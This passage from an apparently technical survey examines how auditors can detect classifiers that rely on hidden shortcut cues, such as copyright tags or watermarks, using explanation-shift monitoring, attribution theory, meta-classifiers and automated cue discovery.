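The method responds only to changes in the data that affect the model. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), the same shift did not affect decision trees with only one or two levels but noticeably affected more complex models. The method should therefore raise no alarm when tagged pictures reach a classifier that ignores copyright tags.

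However, an alarm does not mean that accuracy has fallen. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* notes that the research on explanation shift makes this distinction itself, but that such monitoring had covered only data in tables and nobody had asked whether the alarm comes before the model fails. The paper examines that question by applying the approach to graphs, which are data made of linked items.

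The approach also needs many inputs. Suppose that tags begin to appear in a fraction p of the pictures labelled "horse", and that the software compares the tag's contribution in n old and n new decisions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which the 2023 experiment used, looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Here the gap is about p, and the one-sided test becomes significant at the 5% level when

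n ≈ 3/p²

The test needs about 1,200 new pictures if 5% of them have tags, and about 30,000 if 1% do. In the 1% case, an auditor who looked at individual pictures would need only about 300 (3/p, where p is the share with tags) for a 95% chance of seeing at least one tag.

### What happens to the tagged cat

The toy network computes a₂ + 3a₃, where a₂ detects horses and a₃ detects tags, and answers "horse" above 1.5. The pruned version, with λ = 0.5, computes 0.8 × a₂. The detectors would measure the following:

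| What the detector measures | Clean horse | Tagged horse | Tagged cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA: activation of the tag unit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| PCX: tag's share of the contributions | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Original and pruned answers | Both "horse" | Both "horse" | "Horse" and "not a horse" |
| Difference between original and pruned scores | 0.4 | 3.4 | 3 |

All three approaches can flag the tagged cat, but DORA can do so only if the auditor has recognised the tag unit as suspicious. If PCX learned what is usual from the buyer's clean pictures, it would assign a very low likelihood to any decision with a large contribution from the tag. Explanation shift is not in the table because a single picture cannot noticeably change a distribution.

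Comparing answers has the advantage of not flagging tagged horses, which the original model classifies correctly. Comparing scores would flag them too, which means more alarms, but the buyer might learn about the tag before the first error. Both comparisons depend on how well the pruning worked. In the version of the toy network whose units mix horses and tags, the original and the model pruned with simple EGEM both classify the tagged cat as a horse, so comparing answers would miss the error.

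### When a common cue looks normal

Dreyer and colleagues fit their mixtures to training pictures, so a common cue can become part of what PCX treats as normal. In the prototype for ImageNet cartons, the most characteristic concept was the watermark in Chinese characters. If the network mistook a crate with this watermark for a carton, the decision might therefore look typical. PCX failed to flag a blurry picture from an unrelated collection that a network had classified as "Windsor tie". Many training pictures of ties had a low resolution, so blur was a normal reason for that classification.

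The toy network shows when this is most likely. The tag supplies 3 of the 5 points on a tagged horse, or 60% of the score, compared with 100% on a tagged cat. A detector fitted to tagged horses might pick up that difference. But if the tag's weight were 30 instead of 3, it would supply 30 of the horse's 32 points, or 94%, which is close to the cat's 100%. The more heavily a model relies on a common cue, the harder its errors are for such a detector to spot.

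Prototypes can still help if someone inspects them. Dreyer and colleagues found the carton watermark by looking at the most typical decisions, not the outliers. This method requires pictures with the watermark, so it suits the developer rather than a buyer with clean data.

The buyer's lack of training data is an advantage for the monitor, because a mixture fitted to clean photographs would treat tags as abnormal, however common they were in training. But the buyer may have too few photographs to fit the mixture well. For a layer of 512 units, describing the spread of a single cluster takes more than 131,000 numbers, and Dreyer and colleagues note that these estimates become unstable with little data. A simpler version of PCX, which measures only the distance to the nearest prototype, avoids this problem and scored nearly as well on the bird networks, at 0.97.

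No choice of reference data helps if the cue is present throughout the audit. For example, a detector of AI-generated photographs that relies on the file format would rely on it as usual for every new picture, including those it got wrong.

### How many alarms reviewers can check

A monitor fitted to clean data will also flag horses lying down, unusual breeds and photographs taken at night if the audit did not include them. The model may classify all of these correctly. If a fraction p of inputs contain the cue, and the monitor flags a share t of those and a share f of the others, then

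share of alarms that involve the cue = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The watermark unit in ResNet18 has a score of 0.94, which means that a random picture with a watermark activates the unit more strongly than a random picture without one 94% of the time. If both sets of activations follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of pictures without a watermark would catch about 71% of those with one. Among 10,000 pictures, of which 100 have a watermark, this would produce about 71 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

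If reviewers could check only 100 alarms, the threshold would have to be higher. About 38 of the 100 flagged pictures would then have a watermark, and 62 watermarked pictures would go unnoticed. This would be poor protection against individual errors, but a reviewer who saw 38 watermarks among 100 pictures would very likely suspect that the model was using the watermark as a cue, and could test and repair it.

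Comparing an original model with a pruned one could produce even more false alarms. In the experiment with film reviews, the two models' accuracies imply that they disagreed on at least 2.3% of reviews without the added sentence and on between 38.8% and 61.2% of reviews with it. If 100 of 10,000 reviews contained the sentence, the models would disagree on at most 61 of those and at least 228 of the others. At most about one alarm in five would involve the sentence, and people checking the alarms would find an unfamiliar phrase harder to spot than a watermark.

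### Shortcuts that vary from picture to picture

Reviewers can use their time better if software ranks the pictures by risk. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) ranks pictures this way for models that use a shortcut in different places in different pictures. An average heatmap for the whole collection would hide this variation.

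They compare the model under audit with two others. A reference model learns the same task from data in which the suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex, is roughly balanced across the labels. An attribute model learns to predict the attribute itself. For each picture, the software divides the three heatmaps into a grid and ranks the cells by importance, which gives the rankings u for the audited model, v for the attribute model and w for the reference model. It then calculates

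shortcut alignment = corr(r_u|w, r_v|w)

where r_u|w is the part of u that a straight-line fit on w does not predict, and r_v|w is the same for v. A high value means that the audited model and the attribute model rank the same places highly, or the same places low, to a degree that the task itself does not explain. A similar calculation finds regions that matter for the task. The software then sorts the resulting maps into eight recurring patterns, or shortcut groups.

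Achara and colleagues tested the method on five image collections in which they had deliberately linked an attribute to the label. In one group of celebrity portraits, the model misjudged the hair colour in nine of the ten most typical pictures, and most of these ten showed men with blond hair. The researchers measured each group's error rate on half of the test pictures and used these rates to rank the other half by risk. In all five collections, the 20% of pictures ranked riskiest contained substantially more than 20% of the errors.

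They also changed the model's internal activations while it processed a picture. Each location's activation is multiplied by

γ = (1 − s)(1 + t)

where s and t range from 0 to 1 and measure how strongly the location is associated with the shortcut and with the task. A location with s = 1 loses all its influence, and one with s = 0 and t = 1 counts double. The researchers then recalculated the maps and suppressed the remaining shortcut regions, for five rounds in total. The figures below are the gap in accuracy between the best and worst subgroups, in percentage points, for vision transformers, a common type of image network:

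| Task and linked attribute | Before | After five rounds | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair; gender | 23.7 | 13.9 | 7 |
| Fluid around the lungs; sex | 36.9 | 16.6 | 10 |
| Type of bird; background | 41.6 | 23.9 | 6 |
| Tumour; medical centre | 31.6 | 25.0 | 11 |
| Melanoma; source of the picture | 38.2 | 31.7 | 14 |

Overall accuracy changed little or improved. The gap shrank least for the last two tasks, where the cue may lie in staining, colour or resolution and so have no clear location to suppress. In every case, the reference model still had a smaller gap than the repaired one, so a developer who can train a reference model might do better to deploy it instead.

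The buyer of the animal classifier could not use this method to discover the tag, because it requires a known attribute, balanced data to train two more models, and labelled errors to calculate the risk. Achara and colleagues suggest first using other software to find groups of pictures with many errors, then testing candidate attributes one at a time. Once an alarm had drawn attention to tags, the buyer could collect tagged pictures of several animals and apply the method to find out which decisions the tags affect.

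## Whether explanations of clean inputs reveal a hidden strategy

Monitoring can expose a hidden strategy only after the cue has arrived. It would be better to find the strategy earlier, in explanations of the clean inputs the auditor already has. Adebayo and colleagues concluded from their CCM measure and their user study that such explanations do not reveal it. Cardozo and colleagues replied that some explanations do contain the information, even if people cannot see it. If auditors can extract that information, the buyer of the animal classifier only needs to analyse the existing photographs more carefully. Otherwise, the buyer needs tagged pictures, or a precaution such as pruning that works without them.

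In the toy network, the flawed and pruned versions have identical contributions on every clean picture, so a hidden strategy need not leave a trace there. However, those versions share the same horse detector, and two networks trained separately, one on tagged horses and one on untagged horses, would not. The network trained on tagged horses may learn less about horses because it can use the tag. If its horse detector had a weight of 0.8 instead of 1, a clean horse would score 1.6 instead of 2, which is still above the threshold of 1.5. This smaller contribution would be a trace of the tag in a picture without one. Somebody with both networks could notice the difference, but the buyer has only the flawed one, and its explanation correctly attributes the whole score to the horse.

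### What an attribution implies about nearby inputs

Some attributions are poor evidence even about the input they explain. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this for methods that satisfy completeness and linearity in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Both properties involve a baseline, which is either a reference input, such as a black image, or a distribution of inputs.

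A method is *complete* if the attributions Φ_j of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for the input x and its average output for the baseline:

Σ_j Φ_j = f(x) − E[f(baseline)]

A method is *linear* if it treats the parts of a model separately. When the model is a sum of one-feature functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p), the method must give feature j the same attribution as it would if f_j were the whole model.

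SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. For a single baseline b, integrated gradients calculates

Φ_j = (x_j − b_j) ∫₀¹ ∂_j f(b + α(x − b)) dα

where ∂_j f is the slope of the output with respect to feature j. The software moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages this slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved.

With one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the formula reduces to f(1) − f(0). Four simple functions show what this number leaves out:

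| Function | Attribution, f(1) − f(0) | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| x(x − 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 by x = 0.5, then stays flat | 1 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 |

The functions x and x(x − 1) change equally fast at the input, but x has an attribution of 1 and x(x − 1) has an attribution of 0. The third function also has an attribution of 1, although small changes to the input have no effect on it. An attribution of 0 or 1 therefore does not show whether a function changes near the input, because it measures the total change between the baseline and the input.

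The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the output changes when one pixel varies within a distance δ of its present value, and decides from the attribution alone. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly reporting a change, for whichever model with a change makes this probability lowest. Specificity is the probability of correctly reporting no change, again for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its attributions,

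specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always reporting a change gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No rule can guarantee a better combination than guesses like these.

The proof assumes that the pixel can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range that interests the auditor. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with a piecewise linear function elsewhere, as is true of neural networks of reasonable size. One can then take two models that behave differently near the input and alter each one farther from the input until both have the same attribution.

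Sensitivity and specificity here depend on the worst possible model, which training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average cases. For functions of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the attribution and the slope at the input have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of cases. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance at identifying features to which the output was unusually sensitive. On the three image data sets, the plain gradient and two other local methods were also close to chance. But a feature in those image tests was a single pixel, and they varied it by up to a tenth of its range, so the result is weak evidence about something as large as a tag.

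### Why missing inputs are a separate problem

The theorem applies to small changes around an input the auditor has explained, whether that input is a tagged cat or a clean one. But the buyer's audit contains no pictures close to the tagged ones, so a method to which the theorem does not apply can still miss the tag. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the plain gradient reliably identifies sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. In the toy network, for example, this gradient is correctly zero for the tag detector on a clean picture.

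Integrated gradients depends on more than the immediate surroundings of the input, but only in the direction of the baseline. If the baseline were a tagged cat and the input were the same cat without the tag, the attributions would add up to 0 − 3 = −3 and would all lie in the corner with the tag. That would expose the strategy, but the buyer would need a tagged picture to use as the baseline.

Instead of interpreting attributions, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest querying the model directly: change the feature, record the output, and repeat. This works because a model whose output cannot jump must respond over a whole range of values if it responds at all, so random queries will eventually land in that range. If the output can change by at most L per unit, and the auditor wants to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ, then n random queries raise no false alarms and have

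sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of detecting the change, and five queries together have a 92% chance. The number of queries needed rises steeply with the number of features. For ten pixels that might belong to a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity of over 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries.

The auditor must first choose which pixels to change and by how much. In the toy network, 20,000 queries that changed the corner pixels of a clean cat image by 5% would all leave the tag detector at zero. Queries that changed those pixels enough to draw a tag would reveal the strategy immediately, but they would be a cue test.

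### Whether explanations constrain behaviour on other inputs

A newer theory, presented in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), considers what an explanation of one prediction tells a user about the model's predictions on other inputs. The user initially knows only that the model belongs to some class of functions. After seeing a prediction, the user can rule out every function that would have predicted something else. An explanation is *informative* if it rules out further functions so that, for some random samples of other inputs, fewer combinations of predictions are possible than after seeing the prediction alone. This is a low bar, since it is enough to restrict the possible predictions in a tiny region around the explained input.

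Several common explanations fail to clear it when the class of functions is rich:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions whose gradient is limited in size and in how fast it changes |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees up to a fixed depth |
| Counterfactual that need not be the closest one | Continuous functions; decision trees of any depth | Decision trees up to a fixed depth |

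Günther and colleagues proved that the results in the middle column hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more does not help. For gradients, this is because one can alter a function in a tiny region around each explained input, giving it any gradient there without changing its predictions on a sample of other inputs. Even with a million heatmaps of clean photographs, the buyer could not logically rule out any particular behaviour on tagged ones, unless the buyer also knew that the model was simple.

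Günther and colleagues prove their results only for data in tables and leave images and text to later work. Their theory also counts only functions that an explanation rules out with certainty. This limit matters more here, because training produces some functions more often than others. If networks that rely on a tag usually also develop weaker horse detectors, a heatmap of a clean horse image is evidence about whether the network relies on the tag, though not proof. Günther and colleagues name arguments based on high probability as a next step, but experiments on trained networks can already show whether such evidence exists.

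### Telling flawed models from normal ones

Cardozo and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind and called its results Explainer Divergence Scores. They used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and three cues: a small square in the top left corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal models from different random starting points. They then trained another classifier, a *meta-classifier*, to tell from an explanation whether it came from a flawed or a normal model.

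The meta-classifier was trained on explanations from 70 models of each kind. Its score is its accuracy on explanations from the other 30 of each kind, for images that were not in its training data. A score of 0.5 is chance. Because the test models are new, the meta-classifier cannot succeed by memorising the quirks of individual networks.

Only the scores for clean images bear on hidden strategies. In the table, the affected class is the one that carried the cue in training, like the horses, and the other classes are like the cats. The heatmaps come from integrated gradients:

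| Data set and cue | Heatmaps, affected class | Heatmaps, other classes | Influential training examples, other classes | Concepts, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
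| 3dshapes, noise | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

All the scores are above chance, so the explanations of clean images differed systematically between the two kinds of model. On 3dshapes, a single heatmap of an unaffected class was almost always enough to tell them apart. The influential training examples are less relevant to the buyer, who has no training data to rank.

Even a score of 0.59 could be useful, because an auditor can generate explanations for many images from the same model. If the meta-classifier's mistakes were independent across images, a majority vote over 101 images would be right about 97% of the time. But the meta-classifier might misjudge the same model on most images, and voting would then help much less.

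Cardozo and colleagues also constructed ideal heatmaps that highlighted exactly what each model was meant to be using. For clean images of other classes, these scored 0.49, which is chance level, because both kinds of model use only the shape there. The higher scores of the real heatmaps must therefore come from some side effect of training rather than from what a heatmap is supposed to show. The researchers suggest that learning a cue can affect how a model extracts features even in unrelated classes. They saw nothing in the 3dshapes heatmaps that a person could use to identify the flawed models.

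### The criticism of similarity measures

These results also weaken the argument that heatmaps of clean inputs can't reveal a hidden strategy because flawed and normal models produce similar ones. Two heatmaps can be similar overall and still differ in a consistent detail. For the square on 3dshapes, the CCM value was 0.83, which Adebayo and colleagues would have counted as high. The flawed model's heatmaps looked normal by their measure, yet the meta-classifier separated the two kinds of model perfectly.

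High similarity may also be uninformative, since random heatmaps score about 0.99 on CCM, as ideal ones do. The random heatmaps had an Explainer Divergence Score of 0.51, which correctly indicates that they are useless.

Cardozo and colleagues also object that the older measures cannot compare different kinds of explanation, because each kind needs its own definition of similarity. In their test with artificial explanations, CCM was 0.50 for ideal rankings of training examples and 0.92 for random ones. For concepts, with a negative distance as the similarity, it was 0 for ideal explanations and −0.48 for random ones. A meta-classifier's accuracy means the same thing for every kind of explanation.

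### What the meta-classifier had to learn from

The meta-classifier succeeded only after training on explanations from 70 flawed models that all had the same cue as the test models. The buyer, who has one third-party model, would need to train dozens of similar models on horse images with copyright tags to repeat the procedure, and so would already have to suspect the tags. The buyer could then check that suspicion with far less work by pasting a tag onto a few cat images. The scores do not show whether a meta-classifier trained on squares would recognise a model that relies on stripes, and that ability is closer to what an auditor needs.

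It is also unclear what the meta-classifier recognised. The flawed models had trained on images with the cue and the normal models on images without it. The heatmaps may therefore have differed because the flawed models had seen the cue in training, whether or not their decisions depended on it. Telling these explanations apart requires a third group of models that saw the cue equally often in every class and so had no reason to rely on it.

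### Photographs with a watermark

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) included such a group in an experiment on 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained 25 networks in each of three settings. In the confounded setting, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark in a fixed position. In the balanced setting, half of each class had the watermark, and in the third, no picture did.

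The confounded networks did rely on the watermark. The figures below are the probability, in percent, that a network ranks a random picture of one class correctly against a random picture of the other:

| Trained on | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded pictures | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced pictures | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
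| Clean pictures | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. For each heatmap, they divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's position by the average over the whole picture. A ratio of 1 means this area is no more important than the rest.

This was a favourable case for finding a trace in clean pictures, because the watermark always appeared in the same place and a picture without one was more likely to show a cat. If heatmaps reflected everything the network had learned, the empty area should have stood out in the confounded networks. Instead, the ratios for clean pictures centred on about 1 in all three settings, and their distributions were almost impossible to tell apart by eye.

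On pictures with the watermark, the ratio rose to about 2 in all three settings, even in networks that had never seen a watermark in training. A simple edge filter that does not use the network gave a similar pattern. Across watermarked and clean pictures together, whether a network came from the confounded or the balanced setting explained at most 3% of the variation in the ratio. If the ratios in the two settings followed bell curves of equal width, an auditor could use this difference to identify a network's setting correctly from one heatmap about 57% of the time.

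Clark and colleagues conclude that these heatmaps mainly reflect how conspicuous something is in the picture, and they question whether the heatmaps in the horse study showed what the classifier had learned. But the horse study's finding does not rest on heatmaps alone, because Lapuschkin and colleagues also cut the tag out of some pictures and pasted it into another. The watermark experiment is the most realistic evidence so far on clean pictures, and it suggests that an auditor is unlikely to see a trace of the shortcut by looking where the cue would be.

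Clark and colleagues reduced each heatmap to one number about one area, so their result doesn't rule out a trace elsewhere. The meta-classifier in the earlier experiment received the whole heatmap, and the 3dshapes result shows that a program may find differences that no person has thought to measure. The watermark study also didn't vary the type of network or tune the attribution methods, so other combinations might do better.

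### Evidence from faces and medical scans

Attributions can reveal an invalid strategy in realistic models when an auditor has the right models to compare. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) linked a label to a person's sex in celebrity portraits, chest X-rays and brain scans. They used the same three-model comparison as in their later method for ranking pictures by risk, but calculated one correlation for the whole test set instead of one per picture.

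With one common type of network, the correlation was about 0.96 for the portraits, 0.91 for the X-rays and 0.89 for the brain scans. It fell as the researchers added training images that broke the link, reaching roughly zero for the X-rays and negative values for the portraits. But a probe could recover sex about equally well from the biased and balanced portrait models, so the attributions gave evidence of reliance that the probe did not.

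This method needed only two comparison models, while the experiment on shapes needed 140. But like the later method, it requires a known attribute and balanced data. The images were not clean either, because features related to a person's sex can appear in any portrait or scan. The study shows that combining many heatmaps can reveal a pattern too subtle to see in one, but it does not show that the pattern would remain if the cue were absent.

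A large study of X-ray models gives reason to doubt that a rule for reading heatmaps will work in new settings. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one US hospital and examined 303,768 decisions by each network at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest and tested whether this distinguished correct findings from false ones.

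For one of the networks, the measure scored 0.48 at the original hospital, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A rule fitted at the original hospital treated concentrated heatmaps as a slight sign of error, after accounting for the network's confidence. In Hanoi, concentrated heatmaps were more often a sign of a correct finding, so adding heatmap concentration to the confidence score made errors harder to detect. Chapagai and colleagues studied individual errors and did not compare flawed models with normal ones, but a meta-classifier would face the same difficulty if an auditor trained it on one collection of images and used it on another.

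### A trace in the weights

A network's weights can contain evidence of a cue that is missing from explanations of clean inputs, as the weight of 3 on the toy network's tag detector does. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) uses this evidence in classifiers built on models such as CLIP, which represent pictures and phrases as vectors in the same space. The classifier has one weight vector w_k for each class, which starts as the representation of the class's name and moves during training towards whatever helps to predict the label.

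After training, the researchers compare the vectors with phrases that describe none of the classes. If M(c) is the representation of phrase c, its score for class k is

s = w_k · M(c) − min over k′ of w_k′ · M(c)

A high score means the phrase fits the weights of class k much better than those of some other class. The formula doesn't use test pictures, so it can reveal a cue even if no available picture separates the cue from the label.

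In a classifier trained on ImageNet, this procedure linked "firemen" to the class "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues tested the link on 1,000 generated pictures of peafowl and 1,000 of peafowl with firemen. The classifier recognised the peafowl in every picture in the first set but in only 5.3% of the second. It labelled 93.4% of the second set "fire truck", although none of those pictures contained a fire truck. The buyer could not follow the whole procedure, because it uses the training data both to fit the weights and to collect the phrases. But the example shows that an auditor who finds no trace of a shortcut in heatmaps of clean inputs may still find evidence elsewhere in the model.

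### An experiment that could settle the question

The studies of shapes and watermarks each include part of the experiment needed to determine whether explanations of clean inputs are enough to reveal a hidden strategy. The full experiment would use many different cues and realistic classifiers, such as ones built on current foundation models. For each cue, some models would be trained on data in which the cue predicts the label, others on data in which it is equally common in every class, and others on data without it. A cue test on each model would establish whether it relied on the cue.

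The researchers would then train a meta-classifier on explanations of clean inputs from models with some of the cues, and test it on models with cues left out of training. They would also need to hold out whole data sets and network types, since the buyer may not know how the third-party model was made. They should score the results by model rather than by heatmap, because an auditor has to accept or reject a whole model.

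Another meta-classifier should receive only the models' output scores for the same clean inputs. In the watermark study, the confounded networks performed somewhat worse on clean pictures than the others, so their outputs alone might be enough to identify them. If a meta-classifier given the explanations did no better than the one given the outputs, the trace would still be real, but detecting it would not require explanations.

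The rate of false alarms would matter as much as the accuracy. If one model in ten had a hidden strategy, a meta-classifier that correctly classified 90% of flawed models and 90% of normal ones would raise as many false alarms as correct detections. That could still be good enough to choose which models to inspect further.

If someone else's meta-classifier worked on cues absent from its training, the buyer could use it to screen the animal classifier with the photographs already available. If it worked only on cues from its training, it would be a more laborious substitute for a cue test, and the buyer would still need tagged pictures or a precaution that works without them.

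## Whether software can name a cue the auditor does not suspect

A cue test would have exposed the animal classifier within minutes, but the buyer never thought of copyright tags. If the main obstacle is that the auditor does not suspect the right cue, software that proposes cues could remove it, because the auditor would only have to test each proposal. But the software has no basis for proposing copyright tags if the buyer's photographs contain none. Clustering heatmaps can already reveal an unsuspected cue, though a person still has to work out what the pictures in a cluster have in common. Newer methods automate more of this work. Some split a model's activations into concepts and rank them, some use a language model to flag concepts that look irrelevant, and some generate hypotheses in words and test them.

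### Ranking concepts by how they would correct an error

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for cues in a finished image classifier. They use held-out pictures with ordinary class labels and no information about cues. For each class, the method has four steps:

1. Cut the pictures that the model assigns to the class into patches, and record the activations for each patch in the last layer before the output.
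2. Split these activations into a few concepts, each a pattern of activations that recurs across patches. A patch can contain more or less of a concept but never a negative amount.
3. For each picture that the model wrongly assigned to the class or wrongly left out of it, change the activations in the direction that reduces the error.
4. Record which concepts this change switches on or off.

A concept's bias score is

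S = ½ (E_FN + E_FP)

E_FN is the share of missed class members in which the change switches the concept on, minus the share in which it switches the concept off. E_FP is the share switched off minus the share switched on, among pictures wrongly assigned to the class. The idea is that a missed horse is still a horse, so it probably lacks the cue, while a cat mistaken for a horse probably has the cue and little else in common with horses.

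The toy network, whose horse score is a₂ + 3a₃, behaves this way. If it misses an untagged horse because a₂ is only 1, raising the score switches on the tag detector, while the horse detector is already on. For a tagged cat, lowering the score switches off the tag detector, while the horse detector is already off. The tag therefore has a bias score of 1 and the horse has a score of 0.

Vitry and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, a collection in which 95% of the training pictures show a bird against its usual background. Concepts with scores above 0.55 consisted mostly of background. A labelling program described typical patches with words such as "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" for waterbirds. Removing these concepts from the activations raised accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% in the worst group, the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. Removing the same number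 of random concepts gave 43.7%. Retraining a model with background labels achieves 87% to 93%, although those figures come from a larger network.

The method was less successful at naming the cue in celebrity portraits, where blond hair was linked to women. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, but the labels for one typical concept were "human hair", "hair" and "body hair". The researchers think this concept represents the hair's shape and length, which are only partly related to gender. An auditor who didn't already suspect gender might well have taken it for a valid sign of blond hair.

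The software can also raise false alarms. In a test with coloured digits, some models were trained on data in which colour did not predict the digit. The threshold of 0.55 still flagged between one and two concepts per model on average, and removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%, depending on the held-out data. No concept in these models scored above 0.7, so a threshold of 0.7 would have prevented these false alarms, but an auditor with a new model would not know which threshold to choose.

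Vitry and colleagues acknowledge that the held-out pictures must include some with the cue, because otherwise no patch shows it. Their method also needs enough errors. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) relies on errors too. Its method searches the activations for directions that inputs of different classes share when the model predicts the same class for them. It then retrains the last layer so that these directions no longer predict the class. This needs no labels for the cue, but the directions have no names, so the auditor may repair a model without learning what was wrong with it.

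### Asking a language model which features look irrelevant

Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, a tube clearly visible on an X-ray. A classifier can therefore learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could identify this cue. They trained a classifier on 1,152 X-rays, half with both a collapsed lung and a drain and half with neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly.

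The classifier used activations from RAD-DINO, a foundation model for X-rays. To split these into interpretable parts, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation vector **a** as

**a** ≈ **b** + Σ_i c_i **f**_i

Each **f**_i is a fixed direction, or feature, and c_i measures how strongly it is present. **b** is a constant. The autoencoder had 12,288 features, but only 64 could be active at a time. The researchers kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with a collapsed lung from those without.

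For each feature, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 received the five training X-rays that most strongly activated that feature, with the active areas highlighted. The model rated from 0 to 10 how likely the feature was to be a cue rather than evidence of a collapsed lung. It flagged 24 features as tubes or drains when the prompt named the drain, and 38 when a more general prompt did not mention drains; 18 features were flagged both times. With the general prompt, it also flagged features for heart monitor wires, text printed on the image and the black strip at the image's edge.

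This comes close to naming an unsuspected cue, but the general prompt listed medical devices, image borders and printed text as examples of what to look for, and described what a collapsed lung looks like. An auditor could write such a prompt without suspecting drains in particular, but the result doesn't show how well the method would work for a cue outside the listed categories.

To repair the classifier, Fel and colleagues used the flagged features to find a direction **v** along which the activations differ between X-rays with and without the suspected cues. They then trained the classifier with an added penalty, one version of which is the average of

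(∇s(**a**) · **v**)² (**a** · **v**)²

where s is the classifier's score. The first factor measures how much the score responds to a change along **v**, and the second how strongly **v** is present. The best results came from penalising several directions at once. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, and training on balanced data gave 56.0%. With the features flagged by either prompt, several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced result.

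The repair relied more on drain labels than the naming did. The researchers calculated the directions from 600 X-rays balanced by drain and disease, and chose the settings on a validation set balanced the same way. An auditor who did not suspect drains could not have assembled either set. Each group in the test set also had only 25 patients, so a single patient changes that group's accuracy by four percentage points.

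Switching off individual features has been less effective, even when researchers knew the cue. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, trained classifiers to recognise people's professions from short biographies in which gender predicted the profession. They used gender labels to find the 20 most relevant features, set them to zero and retrained the classifier. They then calculated

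score = (A_after − A_before) / (A_balanced − A_before)

where A is accuracy on balanced test data and A_balanced is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. A score of 1 would mean a complete repair. The best result for any pair of professions was 0.066, from a combination of eight autoencoders.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, also found only a modest gain from sparse autoencoders on Waterbirds. They switched off features that mattered for pictures with one background but not the other. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 48% to 53% with one type of autoencoder and to 56% with another. It reached 71% with a cross-layer transcoder, a related tool that learns to reproduce a network's computation as well as its activations.

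Gadgil and colleagues point out that a single autoencoder captures only some of the features that researchers could extract from a model. A list of the autoencoder's features may therefore omit a cue that the model uses. If so, a language model that judged every listed feature correctly would still give the auditor false reassurance.

### Writing hypotheses and testing them

UNMASK, which found that BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, starts by giving a language model 5,000 training texts without their labels. The model proposes patterns that recur but should not matter, and writes each one as a short rule that a program can check, such as whether the second sentence contains "never". Software then keeps the rules that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another.

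The next step uses texts that contain the pattern but for which the usual label is wrong. If the classifier gives the usual label more often on these texts than when the pattern is absent, the pattern goes on to the rewriting test. This step requires counterexamples, so it could not test "never" if the word occurred only in contradictions. A second language model checks that each rewrite preserves the meaning relevant to the task. In a manual check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the correct label.

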